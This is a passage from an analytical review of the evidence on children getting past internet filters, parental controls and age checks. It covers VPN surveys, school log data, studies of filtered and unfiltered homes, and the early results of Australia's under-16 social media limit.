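or roughly 3 percent of all children aged 11 to 17. Another 4 percent of children said they had changed their apparent location to get past an age check, although they had not mentioned using a VPN earlier in the survey. Counting them as VPN users would raise the result only to 3.2 percent. The estimate depends on the answers of about 90 children, so it is not very precise.

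The estimate is also probably too low. It covers only VPNs, so it misses children who used a web proxy, changed their DNS resolver or got an adult's password. It also misses some VPN users, because BMG Research put the follow-up question only to children who said they used a VPN to reach certain sites. A child who used a VPN at school every day but gave privacy as her only reason would not be counted.

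The 3 percent is also a share of all children, including those who have no filter at home and those who have never wanted anything a filter blocked. The share must be higher, perhaps much higher, among children who have run into a filter and wanted to get past it. The survey does not separate schools from homes or show how often the VPN worked.

Even so, a rate this low would be compatible with the American survey in which three-quarters of teachers said students had used workarounds. If 3 percent of students bypass the filter, independently of one another, a teacher with 100 students has about a 95 percent chance of teaching at least one who does.

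### What one school's logs recorded

A filter's logs record students' requests whether or not the students would admit to them. Turner (2021), in the master's thesis *An investigation into the efficacy of URL content filtering systems*, examined such logs from a high school in Western Australia. All of the school's web traffic went through a proxy that compared each request with a blocklist of 1,393 sites. Turner collected logs from August to December in both 2010 and 2011, removed requests made by staff, and searched the remaining 72 million requests for sites on the blocklist. Turner then looked for requests that the filter should have denied but had allowed.

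Students made 4.7 million requests for sites on the blocklist in the 2010 period, and the filter allowed 56 percent of them. In the 2011 period they made about 3 million, and the filter allowed 39 percent. By Turner's count, 95 percent of students who used the internet got past the filter in 2010 and 86 percent in 2011.

These numbers are far higher than any survey's. Every allowed request had gone through the same second proxy, further up the network, which had a different blocklist. The school's filter let students send requests to that proxy and did not block the sites they reached through it. It blocked all other requests for listed sites. The high numbers therefore do not mean that nearly every student had worked out how to defeat the filter.

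In 2010, 96 percent of all student requests went through the second proxy, including requests for unblocked pages. Turner suggests that many students may have been using computers, perhaps in a computer lab, that someone had already set up to use that proxy. If so, these students had not deliberately bypassed anything, and the main cause was a faulty set-up.

Many of the blocked requests were also for things a student would not look for. DoubleClick, an advertising service that other sites load automatically, accounted for almost 590,000 requests in 2010, so a student could appear in Turner's count after opening a permitted page that contained an advert.

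Some students were clearly trying to get past the filter. Two of the most requested sites on the 2010 blocklist were relay services advertised partly as a way around school restrictions, and together they received about 435,000 requests. But loading a single page can generate dozens of requests, so these could have come from a large share of the students or from a fairly small group.

The adults at the school noticed none of this. In 2011, a new employee who wanted to learn about the filter changed its settings, which stopped it from working and from keeping logs. The problem left a seven-month gap in the logs and lasted until Turner noticed it on a visit to collect data. According to Turner, blocking students' access to the second proxy would have been quick, but somebody would first have had to read the logs and recognise the pattern.

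Turner warns against generalising from one school, and the data predate the encryption of most web traffic. The method also detects only requests for sites on the blocklist, so it misses any relay the school didn't know about. The 95 percent figure is much too high as an estimate of deliberate bypass, and it may also leave out other bypasses.

Logs from many schools would be much more useful. The companies that sell school filters have them, but a vendor that sells protection against VPNs benefits if bypass attempts look common, and any vendor benefits if its product seems to stop them. Vendors' counts would also miss any attempts that their software didn't recognise.

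### Tracking children's own devices

Ofcom tracked individual children rather than network traffic. With parents' agreement, it installed software on the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 and recorded the sites and apps they visited for 28 days. The study ran from October 2025 to March 2026, after the new age checks took effect.

Ofcom reports that 8 percent of the children visited a pornography service in a month. Half of those children (4 percent of the total) visited only services with age checks, and the other half reached services where pornography was openly accessible. 87 percent of visits lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they met an age check.

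One 14-year-old boy searched for explicit terms and for ways around age checks, and went through 15 pornography services in a single session. He switched rapidly between them and Google for 25 minutes, and at the end spent a minute and a half on a page of a service with no age check. Another 14-year-old visited only Pornhub in an earlier round of the study, before the site introduced age checks, and 25 services in the later round.

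Neither boy needed to get past an age check, because many services had none. Ofcom's *Children’s passive online measurement pornography services report* estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography services. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular had introduced age checks and another ten had blocked UK visitors. The other 26, and probably thousands of smaller services, were still open to a child willing to keep searching.

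The tracking data do not depend on what children admit, but they also have gaps. The software cannot record what a child does on a games console, a Chromebook, an Amazon Fire tablet or a friend's phone. The children presumably knew about the software, and a child who wanted to keep something private could have used another device. The results also cover only pornography, not the much more common practice of giving a false birth date to join a social media site.

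## What filtering changes in what children see and tell their parents

The share of children who can bypass a filter doesn't show how much it changes what children see. A filter that many can get past might still reduce what they see overall, because most of them are not trying very hard, and children who hardly ever bypass one might see the same material on a friend's phone. Researchers therefore measure a filter's effect by comparing children in homes with and without one.

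### Two surveys of filtered and unfiltered homes

The most direct comparison is in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018), which starts with a 2010 survey of 11- to 16-year-olds and their parents in 25 countries, mostly in the European Union. Parents told an interviewer whether they blocked or filtered some types of website. The children wrote down whether they had seen various kinds of sexual images online in the past year and sealed their answers in an envelope.

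Of the 9,671 children without a filter, 2,240 had seen at least one kind, or 23.2 percent. Of the 3,063 children with a filter, 505 had, or 16.5 percent. The absolute risk reduction is the difference between the two:

0.232 − 0.165 = 0.067, or about 7 percentage points.

The number needed to filter is how many households must use a filter for one more child to avoid exposure. It is one divided by the absolute risk reduction, so here it is 1/0.067, or about 15. Allowing for chance, Przybylski and Nash put it between 12 and 20.

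They adapted this measure from medicine, where doctors calculate how many patients they must treat for one more to benefit. They decided that a filter would be worthwhile in practice if the number was below 10, and concluded that the European benefit was too small to matter. They also calculated that filter use accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variation in whether children had seen sexual material. In the same data, however, exposure was 29 percent less common in filtered homes, which is a larger benefit than the 0.5 percent figure suggests.

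A threshold of 10 is also harder to meet when the material is rare. The table gives the European results for each kind of image, along with the number a filter would have achieved by preventing every exposure.

| Seen in the past year | No filter | Filter | Number needed to filter | Same number for a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone naked | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 | 6 |
| Someone's "private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 | 8 |
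| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 | 8 |
| Sex shown in a violent way | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 | 27 |
| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 | 4 |

Even a perfect filter would have failed the test for violent material, because so few children had seen any. Whether 15 households is too many depends on how expensive and inconvenient a filter is for a family, and on how bad the parents think it would be for their child to see the material. Parents who have a free filter and rarely notice it could reasonably think 15 is not too many.

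Przybylski and Nash then ran a stricter test in Britain. They published their analysis plan before collecting the data, which stopped them from choosing the comparison with the most striking result. They surveyed 1,004 children aged 14 and 15, each with a parent, and asked the parents whether they used the filters that broadband and mobile companies provide, which about half did. This time the filters made no visible difference. In the previous six months, 39.1 percent of children without a filter (178 of 455) had seen sexual material, compared with 39.4 percent of children with one (191 of 485).

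For violent pornography, the result was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In filtered homes, 64 of 470 children (13.6 percent) had seen it, compared with 31 of 444 (7 percent) in unfiltered homes. The number needed to filter was minus 15, so if the filters caused the difference, one more child saw it for every 15 households that used a filter.

The British survey rules out the 10-point reduction that Przybylski and Nash had set as their threshold. But with samples of this size, chance could have hidden a real reduction of up to about 6 points, so the survey can't rule out a benefit only slightly smaller than the European one. They therefore overstate the result when they call it "conclusive evidence that filters were not effective".

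### Whether technical skill made a difference

*Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (Przybylski and Nash, 2017), an earlier paper by the same researchers, is one of the few to test whether filters work less well for children who know how to defeat them. It used Ofcom's 2015 interviews with 515 British children aged 12 to 15 and their parents. Of the parents, 115 said they used their internet provider's home filter, 277 said they did not, and 123 didn't know.

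Seventy-one of the children reported having had at least one of seven unpleasant experiences online in the past year. The filters showed no protective effect. Przybylski and Nash also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. Depending on the experience, the data were 1.4 to 12 times as likely if filters made no difference as if they did. They treated a factor above 3 as support for no difference, so some of these results were inconclusive.

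But a content filter could not have prevented most of these experiences. They included someone impersonating the child, using the child's password or cheating the child out of money. Only 2 percent of the children, about ten in all, had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable. That is far too few for a useful comparison of exposure to the material that filters are mainly meant to block.

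The test of skill was even weaker, so the study is almost no evidence either way about whether skilled children defeat filters. Forty-nine children, or 9.6 percent, said they knew how to turn off a filter, and the effect of filters did not appear to differ between them and the other children. Przybylski and Nash found that these children were about as likely as the others to have a filter at home, so only about 11 of them would have had one. If unpleasant experiences were as common among those 11 as in the whole sample, one or two of them would have had any. The study had also found no benefit from filters that skill could have reduced.

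### Earlier American surveys

Studies from before smartphones were more favourable to filters. Mitchell, Finkelhor and Wolak (2003) found that filtering software was associated with a modest reduction in unwanted exposure to sexual material, but various forms of parental supervision were not. Przybylski and Nash (2017) cite this study as finding no link between filtering and exposure, which contradicts the study's abstract.

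The same research group interviewed another 1,500 Americans aged 10 to 17 by telephone in 2005. In *Unwanted and Wanted Exposure to Online Pornography in a National Sample*, Wolak, Mitchell and Finkelhor (2007) separated those who had looked for pornography from those who had only come across it without wanting to. Their figures imply that about 39 percent of those with software to filter, block or monitor their internet use had seen pornography in the past year, compared with 45 percent of the rest. This 6-point difference is close to the European one.

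Wolak and colleagues then adjusted for age, sex and more than 30 other characteristics. After this adjustment, the software was associated with 40 percent lower odds of unwanted exposure and of wanted exposure, where the odds are the number of people exposed divided by the number not exposed. The result for wanted exposure is surprising if filters mainly stop accidents. But it depends heavily on the adjustment, because the raw figures hardly differ, at about 14 percent with the software and 15 percent without. In 2005 the young people also had fewer ways around a filter on the family computer, because only 16 percent could go online with a mobile phone.

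Ybarra, Finkelhor and colleagues (2009), in *Associations Between Blocking, Monitoring, and Filtering Software on the Home Computer*, looked at 800 households from the same survey. They counted only unwanted exposure on the home computer, where the software was installed. Of the young people with filtering, blocking or monitoring software, 25 percent reported such exposure, compared with 43 percent of those with no protective software. With this 18-point difference, the number needed to filter would be about 6, which passes the test that the European filters failed.

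A single survey therefore suggests that a family filter passes the test comfortably or clearly fails it, depending on what the researcher counts. This is probably partly because a filter on the home computer blocks a fair amount there and nothing anywhere else. Wolak and colleagues found that young people who went online at friends' homes had 80 percent higher odds of wanted exposure. For parents who want to know what their child will see, the broader figure is more relevant than the narrower one, which better reflects what a filter does on their own computer. The broader figure has probably become less favourable since children got phones.

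### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

All these studies compare families that chose to have a filter with families that did not, and the two groups differ in other ways.

Age is the easiest difference to check. In the European survey, 29 percent of parents of 11-year-olds used a filter, compared with 15 percent of parents of 16-year-olds. Exposure to sexual material rose from 7.5 percent at age 11 to 35.4 percent at age 16. The filtered children were therefore younger on average, and would have seen less even if the filters had done nothing. If exposure had depended only on age, and the survey had included equal numbers of children at each age, about 18.6 percent of filtered children and 21.7 percent of unfiltered children would have seen it. Age alone could therefore explain about 3 of the 7 points. If filters caused all the rest, the number needed to filter would be closer to 28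 than 15.

Other differences could hide a benefit of filtering. Suppose a mother finds violent pornography on her 14-year-old son's phone and turns on the provider's filter that evening. If an interviewer calls a month later, she will say that she uses a filter, and he may admit to seeing violent pornography in the past six months. They would then count as a family whose filter failed, although it was off when he saw the pornography. Just 17 such families, out of the 470 with filters, would be enough to produce the whole British difference in exposure to violent pornography.

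This explanation seems more likely than filters causing children to watch violent pornography. A filter that blocked only the best-known sites could conceivably push a determined child towards more extreme ones, but the survey didn't test this.

Parents may also be wrong about whether they have a filter. British providers turn filters on by default for new customers, so some parents have one without knowing it, and others may think theirs is still on after someone has turned it off. Nearly a quarter of the parents in the 2015 interviews said they did not know. These mistakes make families with and without filters look more alike than they are. If a fifth of the parents in each group were wrong, a real difference of 10 points would appear as 6.

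The British result is also weak evidence that children were bypassing their filters. A child in a filtered home could have seen the images on a friend's device or on a site the filter had missed. The questions were broad enough to include an explicit music video or a page of health information, which a filter might rightly allow. Some children will have bypassed the filter, but only about 3 percent apparently use a VPN to get past one at school or home, far too few to explain why 39 percent had seen sexual material.

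### What a trial would need

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems, because chance would decide which families got a filter. Przybylski and Nash call for one in both papers, and suggest recruiting households as they sign up for internet service. Researchers would need to check that the filter was running, and ideally they would record what the children saw instead of relying on their memories. They should also count harmless pages that the filter blocked, and distinguish children who came across pornography from children who went looking for it.

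The size of the trial would depend mainly on how many families did as the researchers asked. If every family in one group used a filter and none in the other did, the trial would need about 500 families in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in exposure from 23 to 16 percent.

Real families are less cooperative, as Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches found in Chile (*Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use*, 2020). They studied 7,707 parents whose children had received free laptops and internet access from the government, and randomly assigned each parent to one of four groups. For 14 weeks, one group received weekly texts offering help installing the laptop's parental controls, and another received weekly texts stating how much data their child had used and how this compared with a typical child's use. A third group received both, and a control group was only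 reminded that the child should make good use of the laptop.

The offer of help had no detectable effect on the children's internet use. But only about 15 percent of the parents accepted it, so even if the controls had reduced use by a fifth in those homes, average use across the whole group would have fallen by only 3 percent. Use did not fall in the days after installation either, though parents may have installed the controls when their children were using the internet more. The trial shows that offering controls to parents achieves little, but it provides much less evidence about what the controls do once they are running. It did not measure what the children saw.

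With an uptake of 15 percent, a trial of filters would need about 25,000 families in each group instead of 500. A better trial would switch the filter on by default for a random half of new customers and let anyone change the setting. Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025) describes a trial in which children signed up to a mock social media platform. When the option not to recommend harmful content was preselected, 69 percent kept it. If the same share of families kept a filter that was already on, and no other families used one, the filter trial would need only about 1,100 families in each group.

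Recent trials have mostly tested training for parents. *The Effectiveness of a Novel Parental Training Program* (2025) reports one in which 92 families took a three-session course and 65 served as a control group. The course taught parents to combine discussion with limits, and to step in more firmly when they saw warning signs. The researchers monitored the smartphones of the children, who were 12 to 16, and found that time online and use of unsafe sites gradually fell. Parents who took the course also reported fewer conflicts and knew more about what their children did online. These results are promising, but the trial was small, and because the course combined limits with discussion, the effects of the two cannot be separated.

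Zgambo and colleagues (2025) combined the results of several digital safety programmes for parents and likewise found reductions in children's screen time. The studies dealt mainly with screen time and bullying, so they provide little evidence about children's exposure to unsuitable material.

### Conflict, trust and disclosure

A restriction can also change how a child behaves towards the person who imposed it. *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* (Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone, 2023) is the broadest summary of the evidence. It reviews 40 studies from 2010 to 2021 that met its standards, 30 of which reported outcomes. Seventeen of these found some benefit, such as less exposure to sexual content or less cyberbullying, and 12 found no change. Six found that controls limited useful activities or skills. Eight found adverse effects, mainly family conflict,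 distrust, and children feeling that they had less privacy and autonomy. Some studies appear in more than one group.

These counts give small effects the same weight as large ones, so 17 to 12 doesn't show that the evidence favours parental controls. Przybylski and Nash's 2018 paper is counted twice, under benefit for one survey and no change for the other. Twenty of the 30 studies were surveys, which can't establish cause. Only one compared children's experiences before and after the use of controls, and it found no effect from the software alone. At a boys' school in Australia, pupils saw much less pornography after the school introduced a control app, but the school had also started teaching media literacy and punishing pupils more severely for viewing pornography on its network.

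The evidence of harm is no stronger. It comes mostly from interviews and app-store reviews. In *Protection or Punishment?*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) examined 58 popular parental-control apps for Android and 3,264 reviews of them, 746 of which appeared to be by children. Many of the children were angry. One wrote, "I can't talk with my friends anymore, everything will be recorded!" Another, a student with top marks, complained that the app gave her no way to tell her mother that she thought she could manage her own screen time.

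Children who are content with an app have less reason to review it, so these comments don't show how common such feelings are. But they suggest how a control could reduce what parents learn. A child who expects her parents to read her messages may move the conversation somewhere they can't see. And if she sees something frightening after getting past a filter, she can't ask for help without admitting what she did.

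Most of the research measures trust or conflict, not how much children tell their parents, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. The findings are mixed. Some studies in Stoilova and colleagues' review linked controls to better communication between parents and children, or to parents noticing when a child needed help. A Spanish survey found that controls did not make children feel less supported by their families.

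The design of the app probably matters. *Parental Control Vs. Teen Self-Regulation* (Wisniewski et al., 2017) analysed 75 apps and found that they strongly favoured monitoring and restriction over helping teenagers manage their own behaviour. According to Spokane Public Radio's *To keep teens safe online they need to learn to manage risk* (2017), 89 percent of the features supported parental control and 11 percent supported self-regulation. In 2020, Wang and colleagues found that 54 percent of the apps they studied gave children no way to negotiate the rules, nearly a third did not tell children how their parents were monitoring them, and only 6 percent explained why something was off limits.

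Children reviewed apps more favorably when the apps gave reasons or let the family set rules together. One child disagreed with the reasons "all the time" but still thought the app had tried to show some respect. In *Circle of Trust*, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) built an app meant to balance a teenager's safety and privacy, and found in an experiment that parents and children preferred it to existing apps. This preference doesn't show whether the app keeps children safer or makes them more open with their parents.

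### Blocking compared with discussion

Many researchers recommend discussion over blocking, but surveys are a poor way to compare the two. In Wolak and colleagues' survey, young people whose parents had talked to them about online pornography had 40 percent higher odds of unwanted exposure. Wolak and colleagues suggest that many of these conversations happened after the exposure, which is very plausible, so the result gives parents little reason to stop talking to their children.

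The same caution should apply to results that are unfavourable to controls. Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2018), in *A Matter of Control or Safety?*, surveyed 215 parents and their teenagers, aged 13 to 17. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, more parental control was associated with more online risk. But teenagers who had been victims of online abuse or had problems with their peers were also more likely to have parents who controlled and monitored them, so these problems may have come before the controls. Parents who generally gave their teenagers little autonomy were the most likely to use the apps, so some of the conflict that people blame on the apps might have happened anyway.

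Studies that follow the same children over time are better at showing which came first. Stoilova and colleagues describe one in Latvia, which found that children with parental controls were more likely to have developed compulsive internet use a year later, while children with clear rules and a good relationship with their parents were less likely to. This is some of the better evidence for rules and good relationships over software. But parents who already saw a problem developing may have been quicker to install controls, and following the children for a year would not fully remove that bias.

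The Chilean trial is stronger evidence, because it assigned messages to parents at random. The messages about data use reduced children's internet use by 6 to 10 percent, or about seven minutes a day, and the reduction lasted after the messages stopped. This shows that parents who know about their children's internet use can change it without any software, at least when the aim is simply less time online. About 20 percent of parents in the control group discussed their messages with their children, and more than twice as many did so when the messages included the child's data use. Some of these parents reported more calm discussions about the internet, but others punished their children more, so the trial does not show that talking works better than enforcing rules.

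Discussion and limits also usually go together. Wang and colleagues cite research that found conflict depends more on how parents act than on whether they restrict, monitor or talk. A parent can explain a block and listen to objections, or make a conversation feel like an interrogation. In a small study of children aged 2 to 6 in South Korea and the United States, technical limits on screen time worked better when the family had set them together, because this helped the children follow the rules.

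### Younger and older children

The case for filters is strongest for younger children, who rarely look for pornography but do come across it. In Wolak and colleagues' survey, 1 percent of boys aged 10 and 11 had sought it out in the past year, and another 17 percent had only seen it without wanting to. Among boys aged 16 and 17, the figures were 38 and 30 percent. A filter that prevented only unwanted exposure would therefore protect nearly all the younger boys who saw pornography, but fewer than half of the older ones.

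Ybarra and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Protective software was associated with a significantly lower risk of unwanted exposure at ages 10 to 12 and 13 to 15, but not at 16 and 17. Deliberate viewing cannot explain the difference because the figures exclude it. The older teenagers may have had weaker filters or spent their time on riskier sites, and the study may also have included too few of them to detect a modest effect. Przybylski and Nash's British survey covered only 14- and 15-year-olds, so its null result does not give parents of much younger children a reason to turn off their filters.

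Younger children probably also lose less from a restriction. An eight-year-old has little need to research sexual health and is used to adults making decisions for her, while a fifteen-year-old is more likely to resent a block and to have conversations she wants to keep private. Ghosh and colleagues found that their trust-based app suited teenagers better than younger children. Some children who reviewed apps accepted this reasoning, and one praised an app for "giving us more freedom as we get older."

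## Australia's under-16 limit and other national age rules

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. This is the largest recent test of an access restriction on minors, and it doesn't rely on parents, many of whom never turn on the controls they already have.

eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Each platform must take "reasonable steps" to remove the accounts of under-16s and prevent new ones, and asking for a birth date is not enough. The law restricts accounts and not viewing, so a twelve-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in. The Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age* explains that the onus is on platforms, and that children and parents face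 no penalty. For platforms, the maximum penalty was initially A$49.5 million.

### What changed in three months

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is the first report from a two-year study of 4,121 children and their parents. The families first answered questions in November and December 2025, mostly before the limit began. eSafety surveyed only about a quarter of them again in March and April 2026, to avoid tiring them out, so the three-month results come from 803 children aged 10 to 15.

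The share of children with an account on at least one of the ten platforms fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The share who had used any of them in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent.

| | Had an account, before | Had an account, after | Used it, before | Used it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
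| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| Facebook | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% |
| Any of the ten | 52.4% | 42.1% | 85.9% | 81.5% |

About 13 percent of the children had an account before the limit and none afterwards. Most of them (10 percent of all children) kept using the platforms without one, either as guests or through someone else's account. The other 3 percent, about 24 children in the sample, stopped using the platforms altogether.

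Measuring the law by children's continued use of the platforms makes it look less effective than it is, because much of that use is YouTube, which children may legally watch without an account. Losing the account still limits how they can use the site. One child complained of being able to "only view as a guest, which is limited."

The study has no comparison group, and the children were a few months older at the follow-up. Older children are more likely to have accounts, so ownership would probably have risen slightly without the limit. A smaller study by the University of Newcastle in Australia included teenagers too old for the limit to affect. It followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found that over 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).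 Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. If use would otherwise have risen among the younger teenagers too, the limit had a larger effect than a before-and-after comparison suggests. But with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Parents reported a much larger fall in accounts. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report from March, includes a survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. They put the share of children with an account at 49.7 percent before the limit and 31.3 percent after it. The ages differ from the main study's, but some parents were probably mistaken, because parents became less aware of their children's social media use once the limit took effect.

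### Millions of accounts removed

The platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. By early March they had blocked more than 300,000 others, including new accounts that children had tried to create.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with what children reported. Australia has roughly 2 million children aged 10 to 15. Adding up the accounts they had recently used on each platform gives about 2.7 million before the limit and 2.2 million after it. That fall of about 500,000 is around a tenth of the number of accounts removed.

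Many of the removed accounts were presumably inactive, belonged to younger children, or were among several that one child had on the same platform. eSafety also notes that one login can cover several services, so a company might count a restriction on a service the child never used. Some children replaced the accounts they lost. About 35 percent of those who had an account before the limit said a platform had closed one, but only about 25 percent ended up with none.

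Meta's first-year total has the same weakness. The company says it removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026). It also says it has made registering again harder for teenagers, but no one can judge whether this worked unless Meta publishes how many came back.

### Why so many accounts survived

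In the main study, eSafety asked the children who still had accounts how they had kept them. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of children who still had an account |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another method, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
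| A parent helped them get around the limit | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |

Half of these children therefore had no check to bypass. Stanford University's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* identifies this as the number most worth remembering. Stanford helped design the study, though, and eSafety has an obvious interest in blaming the platforms rather than the law. A child might also find it easier to say that nobody asked than to admit lying. But the compliance report supports the finding with information that platforms had to provide by law. That information shows that most platforms did not apply a stronger check when a user signed up or soon afterwards.

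The Newcastle study seems to conflict with this, since it found that about two-thirds of adolescents had encountered an age check. But it also covered older teenagers, and its most common checks included simply stating an age.

Between 12 and 39 percent of the children who still had accounts had deliberately bypassed the limit using at least one of the last four methods in the table. Those four figures add up to 39 percent, but the true share depends on how much the answers overlap. Entering a false birth date is also a bypass, but it takes no skill, and some children had done it years before the limit existed. The VPN users made up only about 3 percent of all children in the study.

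Some platforms made the limit easier to get around. At least one invited children who had already given an age under 16 to take a new check in case that age was wrong. Facial age estimation makes more mistakes close to the age limit, so many 14- and 15-year-olds were likely to pass. Some platforms also allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although good practice is to allow no more than five.

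Repeated attempts can defeat a fairly good age check. If a face scan wrongly passes a 15-year-old one time in five, and each attempt is independent, she has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts and an 89 percent chance in ten. Real attempts are not independent, because her face is the same each time, but she can change the lighting or her make-up.

Other weaknesses were more basic. When a child entered an under-16 birth date, some platforms blocked her for only a few hours, and she could then try again with an earlier one. Some required a parent who reported a child's account to prove the relationship, for example with a lawyer's letter, but did not require such proof from someone vouching that a child was old enough.

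eSafety found little sign that platforms were wrongly blocking many people aged 16 or over. Given how many younger children got through, this suggests that the platforms had accepted a lot of underblocking to avoid overblocking. They have a commercial reason to do so, because wrongly blocking a 17-year-old loses a user and wrongly admitting a 14-year-old keeps one.

### Enforcement after March

At the end of March, eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* announced an "enforcement stance" towards Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. To win a penalty in court, eSafety must show that a platform failed to take reasonable steps. The survey results cannot prove this by themselves, even if they show that thousands of children still have accounts. eSafety needs evidence about each company's systems, including what else the company could have done and at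 what cost.

eSafety had hoped to decide at least some of the five cases by the middle of 2026. In June, the government announced plans to double the maximum penalty and let eSafety demand more evidence from companies, according to Telecompaper's *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for U-16 social media law*. In a statement published with the July evaluation, eSafety (2026) said it had seen some improvements since March but was still concerned about all five platforms. In August, eSafety commissioner Julie Inman Grant said that enforcement action was likely, MLex (2026) reported.

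By late October, the maximum penalty was A$109.2 million and the communications minister reportedly expected eSafety to take the five platforms to court, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). In November, the High Court heard challenges to the law from Reddit and a campaign group, which argued that it unlawfully restricts political communication.

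The published surveys therefore describe the limit before the regulator, eSafety, had made much use of its powers. They are good evidence that a weakly enforced restriction achieves little, but much weaker evidence about what strict enforcement would achieve. Strict enforcement would remove more accounts, but it would also give more children a reason to learn how to get around the limit. eSafety suggests that few children had used VPNs because few needed to.

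### Failing, or too early to tell

Critics can cite other evidence besides the accounts that remained. About three in five children used social media at least daily both before and after the limit. Their sleep, self-esteem and wellbeing did not measurably change, and 65 percent said the limit had not affected them at all. eSafety saw no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying or image-based abuse involving under-16s in January and February, compared with the year before. Even the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in June that too many children were still on social media, according to South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026).

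The government compares the limit to a minimum drinking age in iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). A drinking age can be worth having even if many teenagers break it, but only if it reduces drinking, and the fall in social media use was small. eSafety argues more convincingly that three months is too early to judge. A restriction that most children had barely noticed could hardly have improved their wellbeing.

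Inman Grant says the aim is long-term cultural change, and there are early signs of this. The share of children who thought most people their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74 percent, and the share who thought children without it are missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow fell from 22.6 to 17.3 percent, but as many as before worried that their own child would be left out.

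Much of the appeal of a social network is that friends are on it. A ten-year-old who has never had an account may not want one if few of her classmates have one, so platforms would not need to detect her. The limit could therefore work better for children who reach their teens after it began than for those who already had accounts.

But the share of children who thought that most of their peers used social media fell by 11 percentage points, while actual use of the ten platforms fell by only about 4. eSafety suggests that publicity about the law may explain some of the change. Children may also have talked less about their accounts, which would make social media look less common than it was. About 5 percent of all the children had an account at three months but not before, or roughly one in ten of those who had started without one. If that continued, the limit would do little to protect the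 next group of children.

### What parents know

Parents' awareness of their children's social media use is one of the few outcomes that clearly got worse. Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents did not know rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. The change appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds.

Some children may have started hiding their use. One parent wrote that their child had deleted the apps, then started using them again "sneakily behind our backs." Other parents may have assumed that the law was working and stopped asking. Parents did not become less aware of their children's messaging, online games or use of AI chatbots, so a general loss of interest is unlikely to be the cause. But publicity before the limit may have made parents unusually attentive to social media at the time of the first survey.

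Children might also avoid reporting abuse on an account they aren't supposed to have, so eSafety promises not to tell the platform that a child who reports abuse is under age. Parents could make a similar promise, but it might be hard to keep if they also mean to enforce the limit.

### Where users go instead

Some Australian children used other services more after the limit began. The share who messaged or called people online at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 percent, and daily online gaming rose from 26.4 to 29 percent. Pinterest use rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent, though eSafety had not listed that service. Reddit use, which eSafety had listed, rose from 6.1 to 9.4 percent. The first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second took place mostly in term time, so the limit may not explain all of these increases.

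Daily Excelsior's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban* mentions reports of a spike in downloads of lesser-known apps, including RedNote, Yope and Lemon8. In eSafety's survey, only 1.9 percent of children had used Lemon8 and 0.8 percent had used RedNote. Lemon8 had told eSafety it considered itself covered by the law.

Some moves to messaging may be roughly what the law's supporters hoped for. For example, one parent of a 10- to 12-year-old said their daughter had swapped phone numbers with her friends before the limit began and set up a WhatsApp group. But messaging and games have their own risks, and other countries may restrict them too. EconoTimes reported in October that Norway's planned law could cover some games and messaging apps, and that the government expects it to cover Roblox.

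A pornography site is easier to replace than a social network, because a user's friends don't need to move too. In the UK, the number of daily VPN users doubled when strong age checks on pornography began in July 2025, but by November it was only about 150,000 above its level before the checks. Many of the extra users may be adults, who must pass the same checks and may not want to show identification to a pornography site. Even if all 150,000 were children, they would be less than 3 percent of the country's 11- to 17-year-olds, although a daily count misses those who use a VPN only occasionally.

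Many American states also require pornography sites to check ages. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) found that after these laws, searches moved towards VPNs and noncompliant sites. Search data don't depend on what people will admit in a survey, but like the British figures, they can't separate a 15-year-old from a 50-year-old. A search also doesn't show that the person reached the site.

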